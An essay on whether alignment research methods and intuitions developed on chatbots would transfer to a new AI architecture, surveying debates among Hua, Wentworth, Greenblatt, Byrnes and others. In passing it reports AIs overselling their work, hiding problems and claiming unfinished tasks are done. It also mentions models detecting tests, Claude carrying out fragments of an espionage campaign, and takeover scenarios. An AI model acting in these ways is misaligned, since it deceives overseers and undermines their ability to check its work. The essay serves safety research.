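Researchers who have good habits are still vulnerable to a change of architecture, because they practise each of the six habits through skills, most of which they learned on chatbots.

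| Habit | How researchers do it with a chatbot | What it might take with a robot that plans from camera data |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the training rewards | read the grader's instructions and the answers it scored highly | work out which plans the reward would favour, including ones nobody has seen |
| Compare with a control | reword the prompt, or use an untrained copy | build pairs of scenes that are equally difficult |
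| Change the suspected cause | edit the prompt, or train on invented documents | alter the scene, the reward or the predicted result |
| Suspect the test | make the prompt more realistic, and look for remarks about testing | find out which details separate the laboratory from a kitchen |
| Plant a fault | write it into the instructions | retrain the robot with a faulty reward |
| Read what the system did | read transcripts | watch recordings, and find a way to display rejected plans |

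Someone who excels at everything in the middle column might be a beginner at everything in the last one, though better placed than most beginners because they would know what they were missing. Robotics researchers already have some of the skills in the last column, but many have had no reason to plant faults in their robots or to suspect that the robots can tell when they are being tested.

The gap between having a habit and knowing how to apply it is widest for controls. A researcher in the habit of running controls still has to decide which one to run, and that takes an idea of what else could have produced the result, which usually comes from having seen similar systems fail. Zhong's check for models that say yes to everything is obvious to people used to chatbots, which tend to agree. When Karne and Balaji found that a robot model ignored instructions with a harmful reason attached,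 they also needed to test harmless reasons, because this model failed when any extra sentence was added. The choice of control therefore rests partly on intuition, which can be wrong without anyone noticing.

Imagine a planning robot that never picks up knives when a person is nearby. Its world model predicts badly whenever a thin blade catches the light, and the robot avoids anything it can't predict. A careful researcher compares knives with spoons of the same size and weight, finds that the robot picks up the spoons, and concludes that it has learned to avoid danger. Testing a knife with a non-reflective blade would have revealed the mistake. The researcher was right to run a control, but this one made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

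Some controls don't require this kind of knowledge. Researchers can run a method on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with tools for interpreting transformers, or deliberately mismatch the data, as Bosco and Srinivasan did before trusting their rotation. These checks show whether a method finds structure even where there should be none. They would be a good start on an unfamiliar system, though they wouldn't have caught the knife.

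AI agents may supply some of the missing skill. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to use further training to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers' methods did worse than the best automated ones, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. For this kind of work, years of practice with chatbots may already help less than many people suppose.

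But each of those faults came with public benchmarks, so people had already decided what counted as deception, how to measure it and what to compare it with. Someone would have to invent such benchmarks for a new architecture, and agents that had learned about AI mostly from papers on language models might propose the same familiar controls as their human colleagues.

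## How large the loss would be: the opposing views

Researchers who have debated the effects of a new kind of AI mostly agree on which skills would be easily lost. They accept, for example, that practice at reading chains of thought would help little with a system that doesn't write any. They disagree about how much of the other expertise people could rebuild, whether they would have time, and whether people would still be doing alignment research when the shift came.

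### Repeating the experiments

Tim Hua made the most direct case that the loss would be small in a post of 19 January 2026, written for a Redwood Research writing program about the future of AI. Hua planned to work on aligning language models and wanted to check that this work would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model.

1. A good alignment paper contributes a question and a way of answering it, as well as an answer.
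2. The way of answering it usually requires only a system that people can train and observe.
3. The new AI will be such a system.
4. Repeating an experiment is cheaper than inventing it, especially if AI coding assistants do most of the work.

If all four are true, a new kind of AI would make many published answers obsolete, but researchers could soon replace them. One of Hua's examples is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to discover it. In another, a model learns to cheat in environments that make cheating easy, and researchers check whether it also behaves badly elsewhere. Neither design depends on the attention mechanism, and researchers might be able to reuse the environments.

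Hua also expects tests of a model's behaviour to run unchanged on new systems. This seems right for systems that read and write, but a test made of conversations could not run on the robot models that Karne and Balaji studied, which produce only movements. Hua was more cautious about steering a model by strengthening a direction in its activations, and saw no principled reason to expect that to carry over. But the refusal direction that Bosco and Srinivasan took from Llama worked in a model without attention, so the caution may have been excessive, at least for models that learn from human text.

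Hua concedes that research on chains of thought would transfer poorly. Hua also concedes that a new system might generalize differently, so a test that reliably detects flattery in chatbots could be useless for predicting the new system's behavior. Hua thinks nobody can know in advance how likely such failures are.

The concession about generalization weakens the argument considerably, because someone has to judge whether a repeated experiment still measures what it used to. That judgment depends partly on intuition, as does the choice of a control, so repeating experiments could restore published results faster than it restores people's ability to interpret them.

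Some alignment work depends less on interpreting the model. A reader replied to Hua that many alignment methods assume only that the AI learns. Some research on AI control, which tries to get safe work out of untrusted AIs, assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. If a developer stops an agent from reaching a password file, for example, it doesn't matter how the agent reasons.

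### Wentworth and Greenblatt

John Wentworth expects a much larger loss. In his view, a research field usually has a big central problem that its current paradigm (its shared idea of what to work on and how) may be unable to solve. People then work on smaller problems that the paradigm can handle. Solving the central problem brings a new paradigm, and most of the earlier results don't fit into it. Wentworth thinks aligning a superintelligence is such a problem, so he expects little of today's work to help with it.

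Ryan Greenblatt replied that many fields progress more continuously. People who make AI more capable work more or less separately on training data, architectures, optimizers, code and hardware, and their gains mostly multiply. If each of these five made AI 20% better, AI would be about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as good as when it started. If a new architecture then removed the gain from the old one, AI would still be about 2.1 times (1.2⁴) as good. Greenblatt said that even large design changes, such as Mamba, can reuse many earlier parts, and named medicine and computer chess as similar fields.

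Wentworth answered that such fields make steady progress because somebody has already solved their central problem. Greenblatt pointed out that many people in deep learning didn't notice when this happened in their field, and some may still not have noticed. If so, it can be reasonable to bet on a paradigm that isn't obviously sufficient.

The history of robotics can support either Wentworth's view or Greenblatt's, depending on how closely one looks, which helps explain why the general question is so hard to settle. A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion said that when engineers design a new surgical robot, the main difficulty is usually working out what it has to do, such as which tools it must hold. If they get that wrong, even the best design will be wrong. But the engineer thought that robotics as a whole had advanced through many small improvements, and that in any five-year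 period one or two large obstacles tend to hold it back. Gearboxes were once such an obstacle, and now batteries are.

Wentworth said it was extremely obvious that a paradigm shift would come at some point before superintelligence. Greenblatt was less sure, and had been talking about the period before AIs can replace people at all intellectual work. If AIs take over the research before a new paradigm arrives, human researchers may never need to rebuild their intuitions.

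Wentworth objected that this plan risked producing "slop", meaning work that looks fine on a quick reading but isn't. An AI might produce alignment research that impresses its users but fails on the next kind of system. He argued that unless people understand for themselves what carries over between paradigms, they won't be able to recognise research that does.

Greenblatt thought people could test the AIs' judgement on other questions, instead of asking whether a particular piece of research would generalize, and hand over the work if that judgement was good enough. He asked whether handing everything to aliens, or to another group of people, would also be fatal. Wentworth said that it would be with aliens, and that with people it would depend on the details. He said a safe handover requires being able to tell good work from slop and being sure that the AIs' successors, and their successors,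 will stay aligned. In his view, anyone who can do both has already solved the hard part.

By the end, Greenblatt and Wentworth agreed on some points. Greenblatt accepted that the most extreme future AIs would very likely use something other than machine learning. Wentworth accepted that someone could try to keep using today's methods all the way to superintelligence and refuse every opportunity to change, though he doubted that anyone would, or that it would work. Greenblatt guessed that careful use of current strategies could bring the risk from a handover to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%, which Wentworth found hard to imagine.

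So they disagree mainly about trust, and less than it first seemed about how science progresses. Greenblatt thinks people can learn to trust an AI's judgement without a full theory of alignment, and Wentworth thinks they can't. People trust one another without such a theory, which supports Greenblatt, but that trust relies on long experience of other people. Researchers have some comparable experience of language models and would have none of a new kind of AI. Greenblatt's plan is therefore much more plausible if the AIs that take over the research are still language models.

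The two also judge research by different standards. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* describes a conversation in which Wentworth guessed that alignment was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one. If half of the useful results survived each change, an eighth would be left after three (0.5³). If 90% survived each time, about 73% would be left. Someone who expects three changes should therefore care a lot about whether research leads to better paradigms, as the post recommends. In a comment on the post, Greenblatt described the aim of the control work as "getting a huge amount of useful work out of AIs", which might then help to align more powerful ones. By that standard, a method that becomes obsolete can still have been worth developing.

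### Admitting that AI may change, then forgetting it

Greenblatt and Wentworth discussed when a new paradigm might come, but Steven Byrnes complains that most researchers don't. He estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95% of people who work on AI alignment, safety or governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them agree, if asked directly, that AI algorithms might change in important ways, but they answer every other question about the future of AI as if no change were coming.

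Nobody has checked this impression with a survey, and at least one other researcher left a conference with nearly the opposite impression, that most alignment people weren't focusing on agents built from language models. The complaint is also fairer as a criticism of some kinds of reasoning than of others. A researcher who thinks a new paradigm has even odds of arriving first can still sensibly study language models, because the work would matter in the other half of cases. But that researcher shouldn't consider only language models when forecasting how much computing power a dangerous AI will need or how much warning people will get. Byrnes also objects to the reply that a new paradigm would be "just" another kind of machine learning, because kinds of machine learning can differ greatly in how much computing they need and how hard they are to align.

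Researchers at Anthropic found that steps to reduce reward hacking also made a model less prone to deception and sabotage, and an OpenAI employee called this a serious reason to think alignment solvable. In *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?*, Grace Kind (2025) treated that view as overconfident. Kind found the result hopeful but thought it applied to language models rather than to AI in general, and wrote that a new architecture might put researchers "back at square one". Even if AI continued to use language models, some developers could skip the alignment work or undo it. A system built from aligned models also might not be aligned itself. For example, in a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers split their work into tasks that looked harmless separately, and Claude carried them out.

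Kind gives three reasons for optimism: current models can help with alignment research, developers who now skip alignment methods will adopt them as they get cheaper, and whatever coordinates a large operation may have to understand its purpose. If that coordinator is an aligned language model, it could refuse to coordinate the operation.

### A period of mixed systems

The loss would be smaller if the change came gradually, because researchers could practise on systems that were still partly familiar. Developers seldom replace everything at once, and language models might remain as parts of the new systems or as advisers to them. In many networks, developers can add a new type of layer and phase out an older one later.

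Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest that practice with a new system could work well for rebuilding some expectations. Feedback on prompts is quick, so intuitions about how the system responds to instructions might take only a few months to form. Learning how it changes over a year of use, or what its rare failures look like, would take much longer because the feedback is slow.

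Byrnes doubts that there would be enough time. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models. A team of 60 could do 30 person-years of work in six months. A thousand AI workers as fast as people could do it in 11 days, if they could divide it perfectly. Byrnes expects nobody to deploy such an AI, even inside the company that built it, before it could take over.

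This explains much of the disagreement between Byrnes and Hua. Hua assumes that the new AI is at least as powerful as current models but not wildly superhuman, so researchers would have something worth studying that they could still control. Byrnes thinks AI might pass through that range in months or less. Even if both were right about what experiments would show, the experiments would be useless if there were no time to run them.

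A slow transition gives people time to relearn, but they may not notice that they need to. Suppose a company's assistant keeps the same friendly language model for conversation while a planner takes over more of its decisions each year. Researchers who judged the assistant by talking to it would find their expectations confirmed every time. The risk is greater given Kind's point about coordinators. The planner, whose character nobody knows, would be the component that understands the whole operation, while the well-understood language model might see only harmless fragments of it.

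### Assistants that do the adapting

The loss could also be smaller because AIs may do most of the relearning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a 2025 essay. He focuses on AIs that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and thinks such AIs would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence.

Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which works like ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating empirical research, because humanity has a good record of judging ordinary science, and would then use the automated research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. By this division, repeating Hua's experiments on a new system would be mostly empirical, while deciding whether "deception" means anything for an agent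 that never speaks would be conceptual.

Current AIs are weakest at work of that second kind. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Greenblatt reported that these AIs oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. This is close to what Wentworth means by slop. Mathematicians can catch slop by checking a proof line by line, but nobody can check that way whether an alignment idea will still apply to a new kind of system.

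Assistants might also repeat the assumptions of the papers they learned from. Most of those papers assume that a model has fixed weights and answers in text, so an assistant asked to test a new agent might design a test that assumes the same. Little in the assistant's training would correct this. Carlsmith lists a lack of data as a separate way automation could fail, since alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. A new architecture would have hardly any of either. The interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* suspects that data from human experts underlies most of today's AI progress. If so, assistants would be least helpful in areas where no human was an expert yet.

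Using more assistants wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a false assumption in an experiment. Ten reviewers who err independently would all miss it about 6 times in a million (0.3¹⁰). Ten copies of one model, in the extreme case where they share every blind spot, would all miss it 30% of the time. Human experts share blind spots too, but they have different backgrounds, including careers spent working on robots.

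There are also reasons to think that assistants would adapt better than people. A model is trained on text about robotics, animal behaviour and control engineering as well as chatbots, and few alignment researchers have time to read so widely. It can also run many experiments and learn from the results instead of relying on its training. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, but researchers could train an assistant only on text from before 2018, when most alignment experiments used game-playing agents, and ask it to design safety tests for a language model. If it proposed gridworlds, that would suggest that assistants adapt poorly. A cheaper test would be to describe the robot that ignored instructions with harmful reasons attached to a current assistant that was not trained on Karne and Balaji's paper, and see whether it proposes trying harmless reasons too.

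Byrnes is unconvinced by this argument. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do, and is more worried about what happens after the discovery anyway. This reply dismisses the argument too quickly if the same models could also study the new system's safety, though they would have to do so before it became too powerful to control.

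Greenblatt's more recent position partly addresses Wentworth's concern. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, asks how to make AIs trustworthy on open-ended work that is extremely hard to check. It recommends handing such work over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. The weaker those AIs are, the more likely they are to resemble current models, which people know how to question. Under this plan, researchers' knowledge of language models would be most valuable just before the handover, when they had to decide whether to trust the AIs. That knowledge would have to be good enough for the decision, but it wouldn't have to survive the next paradigm.

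### What would change their minds

Byrnes says that current AIs can't write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help, and on this view language models never will. The other tests in the table follow from the arguments, but the people who made those arguments didn't propose them.

| Claim | What would count against it | Can anyone look now? |
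|---|---|---|
| Researchers can repeat most experiments on a new kind of AI | the repeated experiments fail to predict what the system does elsewhere | yes, with robot models and small planning agents |
| Little of today's work will carry over | methods developed on chatbots solve a serious problem in a system that never learned from human text | partly, because such systems are still weak |
| AIs can take over the research before a new paradigm arrives | assistants remain careless on work that is hard to check while they improve at everything else | yes |
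| A new paradigm would need very little work to reach superintelligence | a rival design becomes useful only after years of work by thousands of people, or language models found and run that company | only in part |

These tests differ in how much warning they give. If robot experiments had no predictive value, researchers would learn this with little effort and could change their plans. Byrnes's forecast is much harder to act on. A rival design that improved slowly would count against it, but if the forecast is right, the clearest confirmation would come too late for a response. People who doubt Byrnes can't treat the lack of such evidence as reassuring, because on both views nothing dramatic would happen until shortly before the end.

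Slop is difficult to test for in a different way, because Wentworth and Greenblatt both expect AI assistants to produce alignment research that looks good. Their expectations should differ if an assistant has to make predictions in advance. Researchers could describe an unfamiliar system to it, ask it to write down how the system will fail and which of today's tests will miss the failure, and only then run the tests. A long series of correct predictions should count against Wentworth's view, and a series of confident mistakes against Greenblatt's.
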